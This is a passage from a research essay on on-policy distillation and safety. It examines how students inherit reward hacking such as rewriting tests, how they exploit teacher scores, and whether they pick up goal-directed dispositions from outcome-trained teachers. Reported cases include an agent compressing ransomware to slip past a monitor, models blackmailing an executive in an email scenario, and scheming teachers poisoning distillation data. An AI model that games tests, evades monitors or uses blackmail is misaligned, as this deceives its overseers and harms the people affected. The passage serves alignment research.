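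*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives an identity of the same form for single tokens. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* shows that if the teacher is optimal and the student starts from the teacher's base model, the student's first update points in the same direction as an outcome-training update and differs only in size. When the teacher's KL divergence from its base is 0.02 to 0.30 per token, the student's update is roughly 20% to 77% as large.

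Real teachers fall short of the optimum, so the identity isn't exact for them. But *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that on-policy distillation from any teacher is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the teacher assigns to a text and the probability a reference model assigns to it. If the reference is the teacher's base model, the reward reflects everything reinforcement learning changed in the teacher, whether or not it was useful.

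Yang and colleagues then multiply this reward by a factor $\lambda$ greater than 1, which pushes the student past the teacher in the direction the teacher had moved. This consistently improved scores in mathematics and coding. When they merged several specialists back into their common base model, the student outperformed every teacher.

The same multiplication should amplify exploits. With an optimal teacher, the student's new target is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)/\beta}$. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 raises the exploit rate from 60% to about 95%. Such a student would be under more pressure from outcomes than its teacher was, even though nobody had checked the student's results.

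A developer can also extract the outcome reward from one model and use it to train another, which may have a different base. *D^2-OPD* (2026) describes a method that scores a student's tokens by how much the teacher's probabilities changed during the teacher's later training. For an optimal teacher, these changes add up to $R/\beta$ minus a constant over a whole text.

### Why short-sighted training does not help

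On-policy distillation is often extremely myopic. Thinking Machines, for example, reinforces each token only for its own score and found no benefit from counting later tokens' scores. By the usual standard, this should remove any incentive for strategies that span many tokens.

However, the teacher's probabilities already look ahead. Let $W$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the ways the original model might continue an unfinished text. Adding up the teacher's probabilities for every continuation shows that

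$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})} = \log W(y_{\le t}) - \log W(y_{<t})$$

So the more a token improves the chances of a high reward, the more the teacher raises its probability. The right-hand side is closely related to the step scores that Wang and colleagues compute from eight continuations, but an optimal teacher provides it for every token without running any continuations.

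In the exploit example, suppose the first token decides whether the model will cheat. $W$ is 2.47 before that token, and becomes 148 if the model starts to cheat or 1 if it starts an honest attempt. For a student that starts from the original model, the first token of the exploit scores +4.09 and the first token of an honest attempt scores −0.91. The student gets credit for starting to cheat long before any test runs, so training reinforces that choice even if it ignores every later token.

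MONA allows foresight only through the overseer's judgement, but an outcome-trained teacher learned its judgement by optimising later rewards. The student's training can then be myopic in every technical respect and still teach it a strategy that no overseer understood or approved.

### How students exploit a teacher's scores

The identities describe a student that finds the best policy. Real students can also find text that scores well because the teacher's scores are wrong. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studied this using three models. An oracle model stood for the truth, a teacher learned from the oracle, and a student learned from the teacher. Because the teacher was an imperfect copy, a student trained on a fixed dataset could keep getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Generating new data during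 training largely prevented this, mainly because the data were more diverse.

On-policy distillation can also have this problem, even though it generates new text all the time. Thinking Machines call its objective "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means the student's behaviour is likely "from the teacher model's point of view". But in 2026, two groups found that students can produce worthless text to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

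In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw student models fall into loops while solving mathematics problems. One wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Over training, the share of solutions with such loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. This happened because the teacher scores each token given everything the student has written so far. After many repetitions, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, so the teacher also assigns it a high probability. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between teacher and student by a factor of 63. When given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it in 93% of cases.

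An example from Thinking Machines shows a milder form of the same weakness. A student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and does not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalise the words that led to this mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the mistake.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a training run that worked with one that collapsed. In the collapsed run, Qwen3-4B taught a smaller base model. By the end, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. Even before training, though, the teacher's scores had favoured the student's longest and most repetitive answers, so training converged normally but on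 the wrong target.

Here the judge was much better at doing the work than at checking it. A common hope about process rewards, that a student can surpass its judge, depends on checking being easier than doing. The collapse occurred even though Cui and colleagues trained myopically, reinforcing each token only for its immediate score.

Loops of this kind are capability failures that ruin the student's answers, so a developer soon notices them and has a strong commercial reason to fix them. But a student that learns a working exploit from its teacher scores well on the developer's tests, and the training run looks like a success. The studies of collapse therefore show how readily students exploit step scores, but they provide little evidence of how often students learn harmful strategies.

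In the runs that worked, Cui and colleagues found that students became more likely to solve problems they could already solve occasionally, but did not learn to solve new ones. The original student could solve 73 competition problems if it had enough attempts, while the trained students solved 65 and 63 of them. This is reassuring because, if exploits behave the same way, a student that never produces an exploit will not learn it from scores on its own text, however highly the teacher would score it.

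Yu and colleagues explain why. The average pull towards a token that the teacher favours is $\pi_S \log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$, which shrinks to zero as the student's probability for that token does. They regard this as a defect because it prevents the student from learning the teacher's methods. They correct it by adding the teacher's most likely tokens to the training target. This change, together with a limit on extreme penalties, raised accuracy from 6.9% to 20.2% in their hardest setting. The correction would presumably also let a student learn exploits it would never have tried.

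Another remedy is to check the teacher's scores against the student's own results. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, used teachers trained with GRPO and found that the teachers' scores often favoured wrong solutions over the student's correct ones. Their method checks the answer to every solution, then keeps a correct solution for training only if the teacher's scores favour it overall, and an incorrect one only if the scores count against it. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 40.7% to 45.9% for one student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for another.

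In the terms used earlier, this turns inherited dependence on outcomes into direct dependence. If the student passes a test by rewriting it, the check counts the solution as correct, and training reinforces the exploit whenever the teacher also scores it highly.

### Which kind of supervision needs more data

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This suggests that process and outcome supervision differ less in what a model can learn from them than the early experiments implied.

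Their method starts from a dataset of attempts for which only the total reward is known. It fits a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on those fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them. With high probability, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

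Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage, which is how much more often the policy visits any situation and action than the policy that produced the data does. Under the bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same accuracy. From earlier arguments, it seemed that the amount of data needed could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

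The result is less favourable for language models than it first appears. If a situation consists of all the text so far, as it does when each token is a step, covering single steps amounts to covering entire texts, and $C$ can itself grow exponentially. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in discussing token-level training. Their result is favourable only when many different attempts share the same situations, as in robotics.

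Even where the theorem applies fully, it cannot settle the safety question, because it assumes that both kinds of supervision reveal the same true reward, process supervision step by step and outcome supervision as a total. Under that assumption, they differ only in how much data a learner needs to find the same best policy. The safety case for process supervision is that the two favour different policies, because a person who reads a step may reject it even though it would raise the measured result.

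Suppose the total reward comes from a checker that accepts rewritten tests. The fitted step rewards must add up to that total, so they will tend to credit the step that rewrites the test, and more data will make them do so more precisely. If anything, the theorem is a reason to be cautious about automatic step rewards, since it shows how completely they can reproduce an outcome reward.

### Mixing process and outcome rewards

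Some people in AI safety debates accept process rewards and outcome rewards separately but think developers should not mix them. Training only on outcomes doesn't reward a model for making its written reasoning look good, and training only on process doesn't reward it for gaming results. Training on both rewards the model for finding whatever method gets the best result and for making that method look acceptable.

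Farquhar and colleagues describe a case that might arise soon, in which a company trains an agent to make money by operating a computer and the agent discovers that it can email ransomware to people. A simple monitor that scans outgoing code catches this. If the company then uses ordinary reinforcement learning and penalizes the agent whenever the monitor flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the monitor misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code, because that would not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

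One reply to the rule against mixing is that process rewards alone are not safe either unless training is myopic. The MONA experiments support this reply.

Developers already combine process and outcome rewards. The research organisation LMSYS (2026) describes a training tool with one setting for pure distillation and another that adds the teacher's token scores to ordinary reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines suggest the same combination as a promising research topic. But when the teacher is outcome-trained, even pure distillation mixes the two, because the teacher's scores reflect the outcome reward from its own training. A rule against mixing would have to cover the training of every model that supplies a score, as well as the rewards given to the student.

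## Whether the student acquires goals or only copies behaviour

A student can pick up cheating from the text a teacher writes or the scores it gives. A more serious risk, which the safety case must also cover, is that the student acquires a goal-directed disposition, a tendency to pursue some end across situations, including ones absent from training. A student that rewrites tests because the traces it was trained on contained rewritten tests may not have such a disposition, and might do nothing unusual when asked to run a payroll. But a student that had come to pursue passing grades by any available means would look for an equivalent trick in the payroll software.

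### Three accounts of what the student learns

The student may have learned only surface patterns, for example, that an edit to the test file often follows a failed test. If so, it would behave like its base model on inputs unlike the traces. Training on honest traces would overwrite these patterns, and reinforcement learning would strengthen them only where they already appear.

In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt describes a less obvious possibility. The student might learn to predict a range of agents, all of which would have written the training data but which would act differently elsewhere. Let $p(a)$ be the weight that the student's base model gives to agent $a$ before this training, and let $D$ be the training data. An ideal predictor would respond to a new prompt $x$ with

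$$\pi_S(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid D)\,\pi_a(y \mid x), \qquad p(a \mid D) \propto p(a)\,p(D \mid a)$$

where $\pi_a$ describes how agent $a$ behaves. Suppose there are only two agents, which solve ordinary tasks identically. Faced with an impossible task, one admits failure and the other cheats, and the cheat starts with a weight of 5%. Traces of ordinary tasks leave that 5% unchanged, however many there are, because both agents would have written them. Now suppose one trace of cheating gets past the filter. If the cheat would write it half the time and the honest agent once in a thousand, the odds shift by a factor of 500 and the cheat's weight rises to 96%. Real training is unlikely to draw conclusions this sharply. Still, the example shows why good behaviour on solvable tasks is weak evidence about impossible ones.

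Greenblatt considered whether distilling a scheming teacher into a student could remove the scheming. He thinks a student that predicts many different schemers might be much safer than a single coherent schemer, because the predicted schemers' strategies would differ and some would be bad enough to notice. The predicted schemers would also have no direct control over the student's activations, and might not control how it responds to further training. Training the student to imitate people, or a weaker and harmless model, might therefore remove the scheming. A small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards could bring it back, because reinforcement learning favours capable behaviour and the student can already imitate a capable schemer.

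Greenblatt also finds it plausible that training gives the student much the same internal structure as the teacher. The traces could contain enough information about the teacher to do this even if none of them shows a bad action. Such a student would act like the teacher in new situations, including its rare failures, and should respond to further training much as the teacher would. It would have long-range goals only if the teacher did, and there is very little evidence that outcome-trained models have them.

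These accounts overlap when a student predicts its teacher so precisely that it puts nearly all the weight on a single agent, the teacher. The student would then behave like a rebuilt teacher, at least until further training, and researchers could distinguish the two only by examining the network's internals.

### An impossible task in a new field

A teacher might cheat at programming only when a task looks impossible, much as o4-mini did in the Countdown game. A student that imitates its programming traces might then have to reconcile a company's accounts with a bank statement that is missing a page, so the totals can't match. The student could also edit a file that sets the largest difference the checking program will accept.

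| What the student learned | The impossible accounts | After training on honest failures in programming | After a little reinforcement learning on accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface patterns | Cheats only if the files resemble programming tests | Stops cheating in programming; accounts hardly change | Learns to cheat no sooner than its base model would |
| A range of agents | Cheats in some attempts, in various ways, and admits failure in others | Cheats less in both fields, as honest agents gain weight | Cheats more, quickly, because some predicted agents already do |
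| The teacher's internal structure | Cheats about as often as the teacher would, by a method that suits accounts | Changes as the teacher would, perhaps only in programming | Cheats more, about as quickly as the teacher would |

The student should also be tested on accounts that do balance. If the files look the same, a student that only copies surface behaviour should act the same way on both sets, while one that has learned when the teacher cheats would cheat only on the impossible set. Both sets would have to suit the student's ability, since more tasks are impossible for a weaker model. The experiment would also need a second student, whose teacher had the same training but with the loophole closed.

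Even if a student cheated on every impossible task in every field, that would show only that it seeks good scores within a task. Evidence of a long-range goal would require more, such as the student accepting a worse score now to gain something later.

Khalifa and colleagues found that their student models' cheating on Countdown carried over to other programming problems. This is only a partial version of the test, because the new problems were still code.

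### Cheating learned from examples and from rewards

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines two OpenAI models that learned to cheat on programming tests in different ways. One, from the o3-mini family, was trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other, GPT-4o, was trained to imitate 6,000 synthetic solutions that altered the tests, skipped them or hard-coded the answers. Each model had a counterpart with similar training but no cheating.

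All four models scored 0% for misalignment on the study's main measure, 44 questions meant to bring out malicious or unethical answers. They differed on three narrower tests. The first used questions that require a tool the model doesn't have, and a confident answer counted as deception. In the second, the model could improve an objective, such as the efficiency of the code it runs on, by removing safety checks. The third used questions about events after the model's training data ended. The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its counterpart on all three, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the first two. During reinforcement learning, deception about tools rose in the cheating o3-mini and fell in its counterpart.

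Imitation without any reward therefore produced much the same spread of bad behaviour as reinforcement learning. Surface copying could explain part of this, since skipping a unit test and deleting a safety check are similar edits to code, but it explains the deception about tools less well. However, GPT-4o, the model trained by imitation, was not a student of the model trained by reinforcement learning. Every example GPT-4o imitated was also a cheat, whereas cheats made up about 1% of o4-mini's filtered traces.

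Wang and colleagues also analysed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. It was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its counterpart, even though the cheating model's answers to the main questions were clean. It was more active still in models trained on bad advice. They also found a feature linked to deception and another linked to descriptions of crimes. Adding either one to the original GPT-4o's activations raised its scores on all three narrower tests.

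One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on a narrow kind of misbehaviour strengthens whichever characters make that misbehaviour likely. This is similar to the idea that a model learns to predict a range of agents. Reinforcement learning experiments gave the hypothesis some support, because models rewarded for bad advice sometimes named a character in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". A single reward number contains far less information than thousands of examples, so the character was probably already available in the model. If so, a teacher and a student could arrive at the same character separately, and a resemblance between them would not show that the student had reconstructed anything from the teacher.

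The character was also easy to suppress in a related model. Training on insecure code had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but 35 training steps on secure code returned it almost to normal, and 35 steps on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. That would be surprising if the misalignment were a goal that could influence the model's later training. But Wang and colleagues warn that the result covers only this kind of misalignment, and some bad behaviours did not fully disappear on a broader set of tests.

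Their internal measurements can't show whether a student reproduces its teacher, because they compare GPT-4o with earlier versions of itself rather than a teacher with its own student.

### How much of the student's base model survives

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of similar size. It groups the reasoning models by training method, with three or four per method. The drift in the last row is a KL divergence from the baseline, measured on one small model per method.

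| Measure | Baseline | Imitation of traces | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral prompt (%) | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Refusals on simple moral questions (%) | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt (%) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Drift on moral questions | – | 410 | 19 | 27 |

Imitation changed toxicity and refusals most. It also made privacy worse in one setting. After seeing three examples of refusing to disclose personal data, the imitation group still disclosed it 82.7% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the baseline and 5.1% for the distilled group. Stereotyping was worst after reinforcement learning.

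These figures are a poor guide to what imitation does in general. The distilled group is DeepSeek's small students of R1, which also learned only by imitating written traces. So two groups with essentially the same kind of training differ by a factor of two in toxicity and sixteen in leaks of private data. The choice of traces and starting models, or the amount of training, must matter a great deal.

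The measures also do not concern agency. A model that declines to say whether it is wrong to frighten a little brother about the dentist has lost some ability to follow instructions, but this is not evidence about any goal it might pursue. Large drift is ambiguous too. The divergence for a trace and its answer together is the divergence for the trace plus the average divergence for the answer given that trace, so a student that had learned to write long traces but answered exactly as before would still show a large drift.

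*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) traces some of a student's behaviour to its own base model. The researchers trained six small models to imitate how seven reasoning models of various sizes reasoned about written safety rules. The students learned to reason in this way but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time.

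The unsafe answers tended to be those on which the student differed least from its base model, measured by KL divergence or the similarity of the two models' activations. Choosing the answer from each set of eight whose activations were least similar to the base model's reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. The method still worked after reinforcement learning.

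If a student predicts several agents, one of them its old self, we would expect it to mix old and new behaviour and to vary from one attempt to the next. A student that had only learned surface patterns on top of an unchanged base would look similar. The result does not fit well with the student having completely reconstructed the teacher, at least for students this small with this much training. However, the teacher was the safer model here, so the experiment shows that a base model's faults can survive good demonstrations. It did not test whether a base model's good habits would survive bad demonstrations, so that remains an inference.

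In one case, students apparently learned a skill from their teacher without picking up its political censorship. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported on students built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS that had learned finance from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that refuses or whitewashes some political questions. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, describes 152 matched pairs of questions, including a pair on the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet-era famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of its base model's.

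The students had little opportunity to learn the censorship. They did not share a base model with the teacher, and the finance data contained nothing sensitive about China. The dataset was also small. According to a passage that one commenter quotes from CTGT's write-up, it had 176 examples of the students' own attempts and 181 worked solutions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* adds that the research covers only one pairing of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

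A broader dataset gave the opposite result. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a small Llama base model on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four answers that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China. The student still denied about 35% of documented facts that the Chinese government disputes or suppresses, compared with about 1% for its base model and 44% for its teacher. Early follow-up work suggests that other political content in the answers may have passed on the habit. The CTGT result therefore supports only the conclusion that brief training in one technical field can leave a student's political behaviour unchanged. Censorship is in any case a way of responding to certain topics, and a student could learn all of it without pursuing any political goal.

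### Choices between an objective and human harm

Some experiments come closer to testing for goals by examining what a student will do to achieve an objective. In one well-known scenario, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns of an executive's affair and could use it for blackmail. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's tendency to blackmail in this scenario comes largely from the model that wrote its training answers. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model several times on the same 10,000 prompts, using answers from a different teacher each time. The tendency remained when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when models outside the Gemini family did.

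The student probably learned to blackmail from examples of role-play. About 540 of the prompts led a teacher to play a role. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and other models' answers to the rest was enough to produce blackmail. Replacing only Gemini's role-play answers removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that learns this readiness also learns to blackmail. Such a student does carry a disposition into new situations, but the goal it pursues comes from the story in the prompt.

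Conmy found a similar pattern with open models. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time when the scenario gives it an objective that conflicts with the company's plans. After imitating Gemma's answers to general prompts, a Nemotron chat model from another developer blackmailed in 26% of such runs, up from about 5%. The increase appeared almost only when objectives conflicted, so the student had learned more than a general tendency to write threatening emails. Two smaller students showed no real increase, one of them probably because it could not follow the scenario coherently. A student can fail to show a disposition because it lacks the skill to act on it, which would also complicate the bookkeeping test.

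The closest thing to a direct test is *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, October 2026). Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of an objective and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then acted as teachers by answering science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly. Students with different base models from the teachers' learned from these answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

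Each student then played an agent with an operational objective and chose between advancing it and avoiding a stated risk to people. The figures show how often students chose to avoid the risk.

| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, imitation | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy distillation | 28.4% | 35.8% |
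| Granite 4.1 8B, on-policy distillation | 33.4% | 42.5% |

This result is hard to explain as surface copying, because correct answers to science questions contain no decisions about harm to copy. The students changed how they handled the particular trade-off that separated the two teachers, even when they wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. They did not become worse in every respect, since their compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent relation to the teacher.

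Part of the signal came from the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Later training on preferences made students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original Qwen3-32B.

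Predicting a range of agents fits these results most easily of the three accounts. Slight differences in wording could indicate what sort of agent wrote an answer, and a student could use that evidence when it later makes a choice. Rebuilding the teacher seems less likely when the student starts from a different base model, but the students' choices alone can't rule out a partial rebuilding. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and the Granite students of those teachers hardly differed.

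### The missing experiment

Tang and Yen measured how students weigh harm against an objective given in the prompt when making a single choice. They instilled the teachers' dispositions directly, without rewarding results. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a student adopts a goal that its teacher acquired through outcome training, or pursues such a goal over many steps without being asked. Nobody seems to have published the bookkeeping test either, though it requires much less.

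One obstacle is the lack of a suitable teacher. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that students pick up a teacher's hidden quirk more readily than the habit of concealing it. But they note that no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, as a model with a hidden goal might.

There is even less evidence about internal structure. Blank and colleagues found a single steering vector, which is far simpler than the rebuilding Greenblatt suggests, but their teachers were only prompted to prefer an animal, so there was little structure to rebuild. To test his suggestion properly, researchers would need a teacher that reinforcement learning had changed throughout, and a way to recognise the same change in its student.

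## What could restore the safety case, and at what cost

Developers can try to make a student safer without knowing exactly what it inherits. In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests doing this through distillation. The developer has a strong but possibly seriously misaligned model complete many tasks, then trains a weaker, trusted model to imitate it. The aim is a student about the same size as the strong model, with nearly all of its ability and none of its bad tendencies.

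In Greenblatt's main example, the weaker model is the strong model's base model, before reinforcement learning. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that today's base models, and somewhat more powerful ones, do not coherently pursue bad goals.

### Why a copy might be cleaner than the original

While the strong model is still learning, the developer has to train it on whatever works best, including tasks it can win by cheating. The model often learns real skills from attempts that contain a hack, so discarding all of them could make it much less capable. A filter also has to be more reliable during this training than when it screens demonstrations later, because reinforcement learning rewards any hack the filter misses. Once the strong model exists, it can produce demonstrations on any tasks the developer chooses, using little compute. Those demonstrations are a fixed collection of text,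 so they don't adapt to the filter.

The earlier formula for an ideal teacher shows what a good choice of tasks could achieve. Split the reward into $R = U + E$, where $U$ rewards work the developer wants and $E$ is whatever a weak checker pays for exploits. Then for task $x$ and text $y$,

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{U(x,y) + E(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

If the developer collects demonstrations only on tasks where exploits get no reward, $E$ is zero and the student learns only from $U$. In the earlier example, the original model tried an exploit 1% of the time, and training on an impossible task raised this to 60%. On a task where the exploit fails and half of the honest attempts succeed, the same training would lower the rate from 1% to about one attempt in 7,400. But the formula applies to each task separately, and a real network that learns to cheat on tasks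 where cheating is rewarded may also cheat on tasks where it isn't.

Greenblatt gives the example of a model that could become capable only by training in environments full of reward hacking, and that may have become a schemer as a result. The developer could fine-tune it not to hack on one narrow set of tasks, which might need few examples, and collect demonstrations on those tasks. The strong model might still be a schemer, but if learning to hack made it one, a student trained only on demonstrations without hacks might not become one.

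Some evidence suggests that the choice of tasks matters. Askin and colleagues kept a misaligned teacher fixed and changed only the prompts, or which model wrote the responses. This changed how much misalignment the student acquired, although the teacher still determined the kinds of task on which the misalignment was strongest. In the Countdown game, deleting the cheats from o4-mini's demonstrations kept one student from cheating, even during later reinforcement learning.

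Because little computation is needed, a developer can also try several recipes and compare them. Greenblatt expects that copying the gains of reinforcement learning back into a base model will continue to take extremely little computation, but he is less sure about pretraining. For instance, he doesn't know whether distillation could produce a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the computation. Overall, he rates such techniques "mildly to moderately promising".

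### How the cleaning could fail

Some bad demonstrations may be too subtle for any filter, such as reward hacks that nobody recognises or sabotaged safety research that looks like honest error. Leaving out all safety research might produce a student that can't do it. A scheming teacher could also poison the data with text that contains no bad action but trains the student badly, much as Geodesic instructed its teacher to do.

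Greenblatt suggests questioning the student about the demonstrations while it trains. At the start, the student is honest but too weak to understand clever sabotage. By the end, it understands the sabotage but may lie about it. In between, it may go through a period when it understands the sabotage and still answers truthfully. To make this period more likely, the developer could leave the most suspicious demonstrations until last. The developer could also ask the questions in a format quite unlike the demonstrations. Greenblatt reports no experiment on this, and the period could be very short.

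A dataset can also carry information about its teacher's traits even if it contains no bad actions. Two features that make the proposal practical make this problem worse. First, recovering all of a strong model's ability may take a huge number of demonstrations, and Dong and colleagues found that hidden traits grew stronger with more examples. Second, distillation is most efficient when the student is the teacher's own base model, but traits also pass most easily through unrelated text when the two models are related in this way.

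Rewording the demonstrations doesn't seem to help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a biased model's faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers' answers to science and mathematics questions. The two teachers' students still differed, and some rewriters added a bias of their own. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method for finding hidden traits without specifying them in advance. Its test cases are animal preferences, so its value against an unwanted goal is still unclear.

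Finally, distillation may leave the cause of the misalignment in place. Perhaps training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, whatever data it learns from. The student would then become a schemer as it became capable, and Greenblatt thinks this case might be "basically hopeless". There is too little evidence of long-range goals in outcome-trained models to say how likely this is. The outlook is better for the milder problem of cheating that spreads into general misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny greatly reduced the spread by changing one sentence in the training prompt, which suggests that particular training conditions cause it and that a developer could avoid them when making the student.

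### Removing a skill and removing a tendency

The best evidence that distillation can fail to transfer something from the original model is about skills. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small models on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove their ability in Korean. In a parallel experiment, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

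Existing "unlearning" methods mostly suppress a skill, so a little further training brings it back. Lee and colleagues therefore tested each model with a relearning attack, training it on the removed material for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and recording the attacker's best result. For comparison, they used a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted material.

The suppressed models quickly recovered their skills. When the researchers trained a randomly initialized network to imitate a suppressed model, the new network relearned the skills far more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as the model trained on filtered data.

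In another test, the researchers trained the original bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to match a model that had never seen Korean. Both matched it almost perfectly, but the bilingual model then relearned Korean much faster because of its starting weights. Two models can therefore behave alike in tests while one retains an ability that the other lacks.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

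$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and a larger $\alpha$ does more damage. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as full retraining on filtered data did. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that full retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

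The results were less impressive on a more realistic task, removing knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The method consistently slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too briefly, since their distillation data amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

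A tendency to cheat is probably harder to remove than knowledge of Korean. Korean has a large vocabulary and grammar, and a suppressed model's English text contains almost none of it. A tendency to cheat may take very little information to pass on, because a pretrained student has already read about cheats and schemers and needs only a push towards behaving like one. Lee and colleagues also had examples of what they wanted to remove, whereas a developer who fears an unknown goal has none and so can't suppress the goal before distilling.

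Later training also matters, because reinforcement learning with a weak checker rewards a model for recovering an exploit, while ordinary training in English does not reward it for recovering its Korean.

If later training selects one of a pretrained model's many characters, distilling the model into a fresh network might pass on mainly that character. The student of a well-behaved teacher might then be harder to corrupt than its teacher, but the student of a badly behaved one might also be harder to correct.

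### Further conditions

Each of the four reasons to expect safety needs something different from the student's training, and none of the conditions is enough alone.

| Reason to expect safety | Conditions that would help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training never rewards gaming a measure of results | Overseers who neither see results nor learned from them; no later outcome training | Exploits already present in the demonstrations |
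| The model learns only plans its overseer understands | Short steps; overseers who can follow each one | Acceptable steps that add up to a bad plan |
| Little of the computation is hidden | Short steps | Hidden computation in the teacher |
| Long-range goals are less likely to form | An unrelated base model; a teacher without such goals | A cause that affects any capable model |

Training the student from a base model unrelated to its teacher's mainly supports the hope of avoiding long-range goals, because it makes the teacher harder to reproduce. Blank and colleagues found favourable evidence by training Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, then swapping the two models' roles. No preference transferred clearly in either direction. For example, the Qwen students named the tiger 2.6% of the time after training, compared with 8.4% before.

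But this protection largely disappears if the teacher scores the student's own text. In 13 of the 30 pairings that Tang and colleagues tested this way, the unrelated teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built on the student's own base. Transfer also depended on which model was the teacher, since a model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A developer would therefore have to test the exact pair it meant to use. An unrelated base also doesn't stop visible exploits from spreading to the student. The Qwen students in the Countdown game easily learned them from o4-mini.

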